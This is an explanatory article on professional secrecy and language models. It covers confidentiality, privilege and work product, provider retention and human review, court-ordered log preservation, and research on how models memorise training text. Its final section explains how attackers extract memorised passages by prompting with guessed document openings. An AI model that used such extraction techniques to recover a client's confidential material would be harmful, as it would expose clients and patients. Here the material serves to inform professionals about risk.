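# Professional secrecy and language models that memorise or leak client material

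## What must professionals keep secret, and how can a language model reveal it?

Lawyers, doctors, therapists and accountants owe a duty of confidentiality, which forbids them to reveal what they learn about a client or patient, whoever asks and whether or not there is a lawsuit. Many civil-law countries (those whose law descends from the continental European codes) call this professional secrecy and can treat a breach as a crime. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, members of these professions have used large language models, programs that write text in reply to a written request, to draft letters, summarise files and do research. Another company, the provider, usually runs the model and therefore receives the request, including any client material in it.

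In two invented examples, a professional gives a chatbot confidential material without meaning to disclose it to anyone. A lawyer suing a supplier on behalf of a small manufacturer writes a memo for the file, recording that the client is asking for $900,000 but will accept $400,000, then pastes it into a chatbot to get a negotiating plan. A psychiatrist writes a discharge letter to a patient's family doctor, giving the patient's name, diagnosis and medication, an account of a suicide attempt, and a remark about the sister's drinking, then pastes it into a chatbot to have it tidied up.

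### Four kinds of protection

Four bodies of law bear on these documents, and people often treat them as one.

| | Who holds it | Against whom | What ends it | What follows a breach or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of confidentiality | The client or patient | The professional | Informed consent; a legal duty to disclose | Professional discipline; in some countries prosecution |
| Attorney-client privilege | The client | Anyone demanding evidence | Waiver, usually by disclosure to an outsider | The opponent may read and use the communication |
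| Work product (US) | The party preparing for litigation, and its lawyer | The opponent in the lawsuit | Disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one | The opponent may read and use the document |
| Data-protection law | The person whom the data describe | Whoever handles the data | Anonymity; consent only permits particular uses | Regulators' orders and fines; compensation |

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality is the widest of the four. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that nearly every US state has adopted in some form. Rule 1.6(a), which the ABA quotes in its Formal Opinion 480, forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to the representation of a client. The exceptions are informed consent, disclosure that the work implicitly requires, and a short list of special cases. The rule applies wherever the information came from. Bloomberg Law's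 *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* adds that the ban on disclosure never expires and covers even facts in the public record. In an Indiana discipline case on FindLaw, the court held that the duty still bound a lawyer whose client had told co-workers the same thing.

A lawyer can breach confidentiality without harming the client. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In re Charges of Unprofessional Conduct in Panel File No. 41310* (2017), a client dismissed his lawyer in a quarrel over a $20,000 settlement. The next day, the lawyer emailed the opposing insurer and mentioned having advised the client that he could not withdraw his acceptance. The lawyer later argued that this was not "that much of a revelation" and could not have affected the claim. The court upheld a private admonition because the rule makes no exception for trivial disclosures. In *Lawyer Disciplinary v. Mcgraw*, the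 West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals stressed that the duty protects more than a client's "confidences" or "secrets", and listed sanctions ranging from admonishment to annulment of the licence.

Doctors have a similar duty, but with more exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part I* (2014) contrasts lawyers with medical professionals, who have statutory duties to report child abuse and to supply data to government agencies.

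Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. English law calls the equivalent legal advice privilege. According to a comment in the Washington State Bar Association's *Rules of Professional Conduct (RPC)*, privilege and work product apply in proceedings where someone tries to compel evidence, and the confidentiality rule applies everywhere else. Privilege also covers less information than the confidentiality rule, because it protects what client and lawyer told each other but not the underlying facts. This limit comes from the US Supreme Court's *Upjohn* decision, which the corporate lawyers' association ACC (2022) quotes in its training slides. The manufacturer can therefore withhold its instruction to accept $400,000, but not the dates on which the supplier delivered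 late. Some places have a separate privilege for medicine. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Evidence — Privileges* (2024) has one section for lawyers and clients and another for health-care providers and patients, so the discharge letter may be privileged too.

Work product covers material that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation, including notes the client never saw. It is weaker than privilege in that, under the US federal rule in the same ACC slides, an opponent can obtain such documents by showing that it substantially needs them and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. A settlement memo consists largely of the lawyer's mental impressions, opinions, conclusions and legal theories. Texas rules protect these even when an opponent makes that showing, according to teaching notes from UT Law CLE, a Texas programme for practising lawyers.

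In one respect, work-product protection is stronger than attorney-client privilege, because sharing the material with an outsider does not end the protection unless the outsider is an adversary or likely to inform one. Two US rulings of 2026 depended partly on that difference. In *Heppner*, a federal court found that a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude were not privileged. One reason, according to Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026), was that the tool's privacy policy allowed prompts to be collected and disclosed to government authorities. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, as the law firm Steptoe reports, another federal court held that a litigant without a lawyer could use a consumer chatbot and keep work-product protection. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) treats both rulings as applications of old distinctions that generative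 AI does not change.

Data-protection law protects the person whom the information describes, who may not be the client. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds both the law firm or hospital that decides how to use personal data and the provider that processes the data on its behalf. It gives health data extra protection, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The United States has no general equivalent, but its health privacy law, HIPAA, binds most health-care providers, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. In the invented examples, every line of the discharge letter is personal data, and the remark about the sister is also the sister's personal data. The manufacturer is a company, so its lowest acceptable figure is not personal data, however damaging its disclosure would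 be.

### When a lawyer reveals a secret and the privilege survives

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Harold Sampson Children's Trust v. The Linda Gale Sampson 1979 Trust* (2004) arose from a family dispute over commercial property. Beth Bauer, one of the plaintiffs, had written notes for her lawyer, Robert Elliott, giving her views on liability, damages and strategy. In July 2001 Elliott gave them to the defendants in response to a routine document request. He had looked at the notes and decided they were not privileged, without ever asking Bauer why she wrote them. The lawyers who replaced him noticed the mistake and asked for the notes back, but the defendants refused.

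A referee found that Elliott had waived the privilege, but the trial judge disagreed. The court of appeals sided with the referee, reasoning that clients delegate the handling of document requests to their lawyers and are bound by the results. The supreme court reversed, holding that the clients had not waived the privilege because it belonged to them and they had neither known of the disclosure nor agreed to it. The court upheld an order that the defendants return every copy and not use the listed exhibits in depositions or show them to their experts.

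Nobody asked the court whether Elliott had also broken the confidentiality rule. He probably had, since his clients had authorised him to hand over only documents that were not privileged. So a client can keep the privilege even when the lawyer fails in the duty of confidentiality. But McGuireWoods' *Does a Lawyer’s Erroneous Production of Privileged Documents Waive the Privilege?* (2004) calls the ruling a minority position, and courts generally treat a lawyer as able to waive privilege on the client's behalf, so it would be unwise to rely on this outcome.

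Courts treat accidental disclosure separately, and the Wisconsin court described three approaches to it. Some courts hold that a lawyer's carelessness never waives the client's privilege, some hold that any disclosure destroys it, and some weigh the precautions taken, the volume of documents, how quickly the lawyer tried to get them back, earlier lapses and overall fairness. The court refused to apply any of these approaches to Elliott, because he had meant to hand the notes over and was wrong only about what they were. A lawyer who pastes a memo into a chatbot also discloses it deliberately, so the situation looks more like Elliott's than like a letter sent to the wrong address.

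Winning did not make the notes secret again, because the defendants had already used them to prepare for depositions and to file a motion for judgment. The court conceded that the contents "cannot easily be erased from the minds" of those who had read them. Similarly, if the supplier learns that $400,000 would be enough, a later ruling that the memo was privileged keeps it out of evidence but helps very little in the negotiation.

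Judges do not always distinguish between the four protections. The British Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) concerned immigration advisers who had cited non-existent cases. One adviser mentioned that he had also put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and uploaded government decision letters for it to summarise. The panel said that this placed the information "on the internet in the public domain", which breached confidentiality and waived privilege. It advised anyone who had done the same to also consult the data-protection regulator. The remark was not needed to decide the case, and the panel did not discuss whether an adviser can waive a client's privilege, a question on which Wisconsin departs from most courts.

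The ruling also contains a mistake about the technology. Text typed into ChatGPT goes to the servers of its maker, OpenAI, where the public cannot look it up. The panel also wrongly called ChatGPT an "open-source" tool; the Law Gazette takes it to have been contrasting freely accessible chatbots with private installations. Fields, a barrister, argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what actually happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read the ruling.

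### What happens to a prompt

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that computes with them. To train the model, the developer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), has the model predict each next token, and after each batch of predictions adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode general patterns of language. They sometimes also encode particular passages that the model can then reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialised collection of text, such as a firm's past contracts.

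A model's weights, θ, change during training but stay fixed when it answers a question. The prompt consists of the user's words, any attached files and the provider's own instructions. The model uses the prompt and the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, written p(next token | prompt, θ). The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

Processing the settlement memo does not change the model's weights, so they contain no trace of it if the supplier's lawyer asks the same model a question a minute later. Chatbots that seem to remember earlier conversations rely on surrounding software that saves the text and puts it back into the prompt.

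Retrieval also adds text to the prompt without training the model on it. Software searches a store of documents and copies in the passages relevant to the question. Deleting a document from the store keeps it out of later answers, whereas deleting it from a training collection does not change a model that has already trained on it.

The ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI, summarised in The Bar Examiner, mentions "self-learning" tools that learn as they gather more data. Typical commercial chatbots learn from a prompt only if someone saves it and includes it in a later training run, although "self-learning" suggests that they absorb each prompt as it arrives.

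### Five routes out

The simplest way client material can leak is through storage. Providers commonly keep prompts, files and answers for some time after a session, a practice known as retention. Some of their staff or contractors may be able to read this material, and so may a thief. Law firms faced data theft long before chatbots. Richardson and Snyder (2022), writing on what data breaches mean for lawyers' duties, cite a 2019 newspaper report of cyber incidents at dozens of Texas firms. The risk depends heavily on the terms of sale. A consumer tool comes with standard public terms, while an enterprise tool, often built on the same model, comes with a contract that limits retention, training and access.

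A court or prosecutor can demand the text a provider stores. A lawyer who receives a subpoena for a client's file must oppose it on any reasonable ground, including privilege, according to a 1994 ethics opinion discussed in GPSolo (2023), an ABA magazine. A provider has no such professional duty to the lawyer's client, and it may not know that the text on its servers is privileged.

A leak through later training requires more steps. The provider has to save the memo, select it for training and miss it when filtering out sensitive text. The new model then has to memorise it, and a stranger has to enter a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. If a firm fine-tunes a model on its own client files, the first three steps are unnecessary because the confidential documents are the training set.

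Client material can also leak through the software around the model, such as accounts, saved histories, temporary copies kept for speed, shared links, and connections to email and document stores. A fault in any of these can show one customer's text to another. Such a leak doesn't involve the model's weights, so it can happen even if the provider never trains on customer data.

The last route is a leak between teams inside the same firm. Large firms sometimes act for clients whose interests conflict, and they separate the teams with an ethical wall, a barrier that stops each team from seeing the other's files or discussing the work. Suppose another team at the manufacturer's law firm advises the supplier's parent company, and the firm installs a retrieval tool with access to all its documents. A lawyer on that team asks what sums manufacturers have been settling for, and the tool copies the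 memo into the prompt. Careful permissions can prevent this, provided the tool checks what each user may open before it searches. Permissions help much less with a model fine-tuned on all the firm's files, because the weights do not record which team may see which sentence.

The main danger with the settlement memo is that the opponent learns one figure before the case settles. The figure loses most of its value after that, so a model trained a year later is a minor threat unless the litigation drags on. A demand from the opponent, a software fault or a gap in the ethical wall could do the damage within days. An answer advising the supplier to offer about $400,000 would be enough, even if it didn't quote the memo.

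The discharge letter stays sensitive for the rest of the patient's life, and many people might want it, such as an employer, an insurer or a former spouse in a custody case. Storage and compulsion threaten it for as long as a copy exists. Leakage through training is slow, but that doesn't reduce the risk, because the letter stays sensitive. A software fault would expose it just as it would the memo. Hospitals also have an equivalent of the ethical wall, in records that only the treating team should open, and a badly configured retrieval tool can show these to other people. Removing the patient's name protects less than it seems to, because a date, a town and the details of a suicide attempt may be enough for a neighbour to recognise both the patient and the sister.

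## What do providers keep, who can read it, and who can demand it?

When a lawyer pastes a settlement memo into a chatbot and deletes the chat an hour later, a copy can stay on the provider's servers for weeks. How long it stays there and who may read it depend on the provider and the product, so a firm has to check the terms that apply to its own use. OpenAI's terms are a useful example because a US court overrode them in 2025.

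### From sending to deletion

Suppose the lawyer has an ordinary personal ChatGPT account. Encryption protects the memo on its way to OpenAI's servers, but it does not hide the memo from OpenAI, because the servers need readable text to compute a reply.

OpenAI then saves the memo and the reply in the account's history. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays there until the user deletes it. A deleted chat disappears from the user's view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days. There are exceptions for security, legal obligations, and chats OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. A de-identified copy of the memo could therefore remain after the lawyer deletes the chat.

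Uploading the memo as a file creates another copy, which ChatGPT can save separately from the conversation. Deleting the chat does not delete the saved file, and once the user deletes that file, OpenAI's backups may hold it for up to 30 more days. A "temporary chat" stays out of the history and is not used for training, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

Software also scans conversations for signs of dangerous behaviour, and staff can review what it flags. If they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI may contact the police. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* describes a Florida case in which OpenAI alerted the FBI to a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats. Such software might also flag a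 psychiatrist's letter that quotes a patient's threats, and a reviewer at the provider would then read the letter to find out who made them.

Finally, the memo may become training material. OpenAI may use prompts, replies and uploaded files from personal accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

### Who reads the conversations

OpenAI says its staff and contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support and fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of model improvement removes only the last reason. OpenAI logs each access and trains the people who have access. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review, and pasting in a client's file is hard to reconcile with that request.

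For the fourth reason, OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies, according to leaked documents reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). The contractors do not see usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where in the world they may live.

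Before the contractors see a conversation, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes, including missing uncommon identifiers and removing too little when it has little context. In the discharge letter, it might remove the patient's name but leave the town, the date and the circumstances of the suicide attempt. Even a perfect filter would leave the client's lowest figure in the settlement memo, because that figure is not personal information.

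The professional confidentiality rule covers even harmless disclosures, though the practical danger from any one reader is small. A contractor in another country is unlikely to care what a small manufacturer will settle for, and OpenAI binds its contractors to confidentiality.

Other providers also have people read users' chats. Constantin reports that Anthropic does this for users who switch the relevant setting on, after removing account identifiers, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. A professional who has never opened the settings page may therefore have chats read by people at one company but not at another.

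Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The dispute over consent may well depend on how clearly OpenAI told users about the review. When Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked where OpenAI had told them, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story had appeared.

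European law puts more weight on notice. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must tell people about a transfer of their data before it happens, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On that reading, OpenAI would have to tell European users about its contractors even if the contractors could not see usernames.

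### What a business contract changes

By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or its API. The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Many legal and medical tools work this way. Storage rules vary more, as the table shows. The table's last column concerns the 2025 court order that suspended ordinary deletion.

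| OpenAI product | Does OpenAI train on the content? | How long does OpenAI store it? | Did the 2025 order apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | It may, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) | Not by default | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | No |
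| API on standard terms | Not by default | Up to 30 days in safety logs; longer for some features | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Not by default | Not at all, with exceptions | No |

A provider's promise not to train on client material does not stop the stored text from being stolen, subpoenaed or read by a curious employee. For a short-lived secret like the one in the settlement memo, how long the provider keeps the text matters more than whether it trains on the text by default.

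A firm that buys a legal research tool also has to ask what records the seller keeps. The seller may have a strict contract with OpenAI and still keep its own log of every question its customers ask.

### Zero data retention

OpenAI ordinarily logs API prompts and answers to detect abuse. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves customers' content out of these logs and overrides any instruction from the customer's software to save a response for later. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. The arrangement applies to the API, so a lawyer cannot turn it on for a personal ChatGPT account.

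The largest gap in zero data retention is for features that cannot work without storage. It does not cover uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs, large batches of requests or vector stores (searchable collections of documents, used for retrieval), and OpenAI may keep their contents until the customer deletes them. Law firms are likely to want several of these features because they let a model search past contracts or learn from them, so a firm with zero data retention on its account can still have thousands of client documents on OpenAI's servers.

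Some of the other exceptions last a day or less. The system can keep encrypted intermediate results on the machine that processed a long document for up to 24 hours, which saves computation if the customer sends the document again. If the customer's software asks for an answer to run in the background, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so that the software can collect it. A later demand is much less likely to obtain the text from these copies than from a 30-day log.

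OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material, and keeps any image that its software flags for human review, whatever the customer's retention settings. This matters more for a few professionals, such as paediatricians and defence lawyers, whose clinical photographs or case files might be flagged.

OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers after written notice. In one version of this withdrawal, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may store content that its software flags as a likely breach of its rules, and have people read that content. In another, it keeps content in encrypted logs and excludes human reviewers unless the law requires them. OpenAI has a reason to want some record, because a series of requests can add up to an attack even when each one looks harmless, and without a record it can't go back and compare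 them.

OpenAI's promise does not cover connections to other services. If a tool sends part of a prompt to another company's server, that company's retention policy applies to the copy it receives. OpenAI also offers hospitals a contract under which they can process patient records in line with HIPAA, but the contract does not cover live web search.

In 2025 OpenAI told business customers with zero data retention that it "never" retained their prompts or its answers. Its developer documentation lists exceptions, and is a better guide to what a firm is buying. Zero data retention still removes the copy that outsiders are most likely to ask for, and in the copyright litigation it kept customers' text out of a court order that covered most other users.

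### How a lawsuit suspended deletion

The New York Times, other newspapers and a group of authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted users' conversations as evidence of how ChatGPT produces text that they say infringes their rights, and they feared that OpenAI would delete them. Law360 reported that in January 2025 the court refused to make OpenAI preserve every log, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted.

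After the plaintiffs asked again, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further order. Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she denied the company's request to reconsider. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete their chats because they have used the model to infringe copyright.

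So a lawyer who pasted in a client's memo on 14 May 2025 and deleted it that afternoon did not get the deletion OpenAI had promised, even if neither lawyer nor client had any connection to the newspapers. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists personal accounts, Team accounts and API customers without zero data retention as affected. Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt, as were customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored. Small firms had particular reason to be surprised, because OpenAI kept Team users' deleted chats even though Team was a business product with a promise not to train on customer data.

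OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. That October, the company wrote that it would keep storing some user data from April to September 2025 because the Times still demanded it. It added that it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The period starts before the order, presumably because OpenAI kept deleted chats for 30 days and so still had those deleted in mid-April when Wang ruled. Only a small legal and security team could open the data, and OpenAI had not given it to anyone.

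The plaintiffs also wanted to read users' conversations, and on 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified logs. In December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had failed to show how its users' privacy was at risk, given that the logs were de-identified and covered by a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with confidential material.

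Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Both judges rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The offer would have kept most irrelevant conversations, including any client memos, away from the newspapers' lawyers. In March Wang added 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop the model reproducing protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

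Any particular memo is unlikely to have been in the first sample. OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample's 20 million are at most about one in 500. De-identification would do little to protect a memo that was included, for the same reason that Privacy Filter would not, but the protective order limits what readers can do with what they learn. The preservation order is the more worrying of the two for professionals. A firm that relied on the 30-day limit in OpenAI's terms would have been wrong for more than four months, through no fault of its own or OpenAI's.

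### Demands aimed at one person

Most legal demands are much narrower than the newspapers'. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny share of its more than 900 million users, but the low average risk is little reassurance to a litigator, because these demands fall on people already under investigation or in a dispute.

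Police and opposing parties can often obtain conversations without going to the provider. Police often find them by searching a phone, and the other side in a lawsuit can ask the user for them. TechSpot reports that defence lawyers obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health. He had asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome, but they show that a client can put settlement talk into a chatbot without the lawyer's knowledge, whatever contract the lawyer's own firm has signed.

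Courts do not grant every demand, and a court in New York has quashed one subpoena for ChatGPT records. The provider's terms can also matter, as the privacy policy did in *Heppner*.

### Keeping no record, and having to explain

Professionals therefore have good reason to want the provider to keep nothing, but at the end of 2026 US prosecutors gained a reason to question that choice.

On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes, the internal controls meant to prevent and detect wrongdoing, at companies that develop or use AI. The department calls the technology "Super Intelligence", as an executive order of September 2026 directs, but the underlying legal definition is broad enough to cover ordinary office software. Attorney General Todd Blanche's memorandum directs prosecutors to look at whether a company's records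 "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of what the system then did. According to Robinson (2026), Blanche gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine to see whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use. Prosecutors should also ask whether the company kept other evidence, whether independent staff could rebuild an AI agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

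Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance, according to Blanche, creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular method of record-keeping, and that the department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of AI. Under most statutes, weak controls do not by themselves prove criminal intent. But a company that hopes for leniency will want to show that its controls were sound, which will be harder if nobody can tell what its software did.

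How sharply the two aims conflict depends on what the AI does. If a lawyer asks for a negotiating plan, reads it and then decides what to offer, letters and file notes record the decision in the usual way, and the provider's log adds little. At the other extreme, Robinson describes an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the other side and books the order overnight, with no employee involved. If the manufacturer used such an agent and someone later alleged fraud, a log would be the only record of the manufacturer's instructions, since the emails would show only what the agent did.

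Zero data retention limits what the provider keeps, but a firm can still record prompts, answers and actions on its own servers. This arrangement resolves much of the conflict. Anyone who wants the text then has to ask the firm, which, unlike OpenAI, has a duty to object. The arrangement also fits the Justice Department's question about other evidence.

The firm's own log also has drawbacks. A record of every question its lawyers have asked would attract thieves, and it needs the same ethical walls as the client files. An opponent can demand it, and a judge may find that parts of it are not privileged. Investigators may also trust it less than a provider's copy, because the firm under suspicion controls it. A firm can reduce these risks by keeping full logs only where an agent acts without a person's approval, and by deleting the rest on a fixed schedule that it suspends when litigation or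 an investigation is likely. Prosecutors have not yet shown how they will treat a company that chose zero data retention to protect other people's secrets, so a firm that makes this choice would be wise to record its reasons at the time.

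## How does a model come to memorise a document?

A model trained on a firm's logs may retain some of their text even after the firm deletes the logs on schedule, although models do not memorise most of their training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sequences in their training data. Memorisation is very uneven, so these averages are a poor guide to whether a model has memorised a particular memo.

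### How training stores a passage

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. *AI Safety* (Savine, 2024), a thesis on models fine-tuned on medical text, gives the formula. Each token in a document adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the ones before it. A token adds almost nothing when p is close to 1, and adds more as p falls.

Suppose the training set includes the settlement memo, with the sentence "Our client will accept $400,000". After "Our", a model already trained on legal text might give "client" a probability of 0.9, which adds about 0.1 to the loss. After "accept $", nothing in the preceding words favours one round sum over another, so the model might give "400,000" (counted here as one token) a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9. Training then adjusts the weights to make each correct token more probable. The push at the model's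 output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so the push for the figure is about ten times as strong as the push for "client".

The two pushes have different effects. Grammar and lawyers' habits help to predict "client" in millions of documents, so training on that word mostly strengthens general patterns. No general pattern predicts $400,000, so the loss on that token can fall only if the model memorises the secret, meaning that its weights link the sum to the particular words before it. A single push is usually too small to create this link, and training on other documents can undo it. Savine notes that a model could in theory reach the lowest possible loss by memorising what follows every passage in its training set, but that the size of modern training sets mostly prevents this.

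Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this kind of storage in isolation. They generated 100,000 random strings of 100 ones and zeros and trained small models to predict each next digit, presenting some strings far more often than others. Random digits have no pattern, so a model could beat 50 per cent accuracy only by storing the strings. The models stored roughly 0.5 to 1 bit for each parameter (each number in the weights). Storing a settlement figure that could be any of a thousand round sums takes about ten bits, so a model with billions of parameters has room for it.

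The models also memorised new strings faster after training on earlier ones. When a new set of strings replaced the old one partway through training, accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. This helps explain how a large model, after long training, could memorise a name or case number that appears only once.

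Nguyen and colleagues then looked for where the models stored the strings. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, contain attention layers, which gather information from earlier tokens, and feedforward layers, which process the result at each position. In the one-layer models, the attention layer identified which string the model was working on, and the feedforward layer stored what came next. The researchers took a model that had been trained on the second set of strings and could no longer reproduce the first. They restored its old feedforward weights but kept the new attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance.

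In a larger model, the parties' names and the case number might similarly act as an address at which the figure is stored. But these models were tiny and were trained only on random strings, whereas in a commercial model memorised text must compete with general patterns of language for the same weights.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) use "memorised" to mean only that suitable instructions can make a model generate a very close copy of its training text. They stress that the model does not contain bit-for-bit copies of that text. Nobody can find a memo in the weights and delete it, but *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that the weights must encode a long, distinctive passage if the model produces it when it was not in the prompt.

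### What makes memorisation more likely

The main drivers of memorisation are model size, the number of copies of a document in the training data and the length of the prompt. Researchers knew this by 2022, when Carlini and colleagues examined all three, according to *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). In 2024 Hayes and colleagues saw the same trends in Pythia, a family of open research models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. Given the start of an email, the 1-billion-parameter model continued it exactly in 0.76 per cent of cases, and the 12-billion-parameter model in 3.07 per cent. Phone numbers that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract. Later work has mostly confirmed these trends, with some important qualifications.

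The effect of repeating a document depends on how much other text is in the training set. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted biographies, book passages and other documents. They chose at random how many times to insert each one, from 0 to 256, so that they could measure the effect of repetition. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion.

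Timing mattered too. A model that received the inserted documents only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. A model that received them only in the last quarter memorised more than one that received them throughout. These results are discouraging for a firm that wants to fine-tune a model on its client files, since those files form a small training set and come last. Wei and colleagues inserted their documents during the original training, so applying their results to fine-tuning is extrapolation, but I don't expect fine-tuning to be safer.

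Fine-tuning also tends to go over the same documents several times, and each extra pass has much the same effect as adding another copy. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on German hospital records and other data for 10 to 25 passes. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) warns that beyond a certain number of repetitions models tend to memorise their training data and do worse on new text, so a firm has a practical reason to stop early, besides secrecy. Stopping early isn't a complete defence, though. Szep and colleagues stopped early, and their models could still reproduce names from the hospital records, even though the task never required the models to output a name.

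Removing exact duplicates does less to prevent memorisation than one might hope. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, a model can piece together a memory from passages that only partly overlap. A law firm's files contain many such passages. The settlement memo probably has two earlier drafts, a covering email that repeats the figure, and a later note that quotes it.

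But the number of times a secret appears in the training data does not predict very well whether it will leak. In the hospital records, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger. They suspect that the surrounding text, and how useful a name is for the task, matter more. A firm therefore cannot treat a document as safe for training just because it names the client only once.

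Larger models generally memorise more, and in *Hubble* the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it than the 1-billion-parameter models did. But *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds large differences between model families, and a more capable model does not necessarily memorise more. In the hospital experiments, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names that came out of models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

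A longer prompt helps an attacker up to a point. Szep and colleagues had much more success with 50 tokens of the original text than with 25, but longer prompts added little. Where the prompt starts in the text also matters. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that models recalled repeated excerpts far better when prompted from near the beginning than from random points inside them. A figure on the third page of a memo should therefore be harder to extract than one in the opening paragraph.

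### With and without the opening words

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, distinguish memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a training passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage in reply to a prompt, and a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

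The usual test assumes that the attacker knows how the document begins. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training document, a little under 40 words, and checks whether it continues with the next 50. The supplier's lawyers do not have the memo, but the openings of legal documents are unusually easy to guess. The lawyers know the court, the case number, the parties and the name of the opposing firm, and most of them could write a plausible "privileged and confidential" heading.

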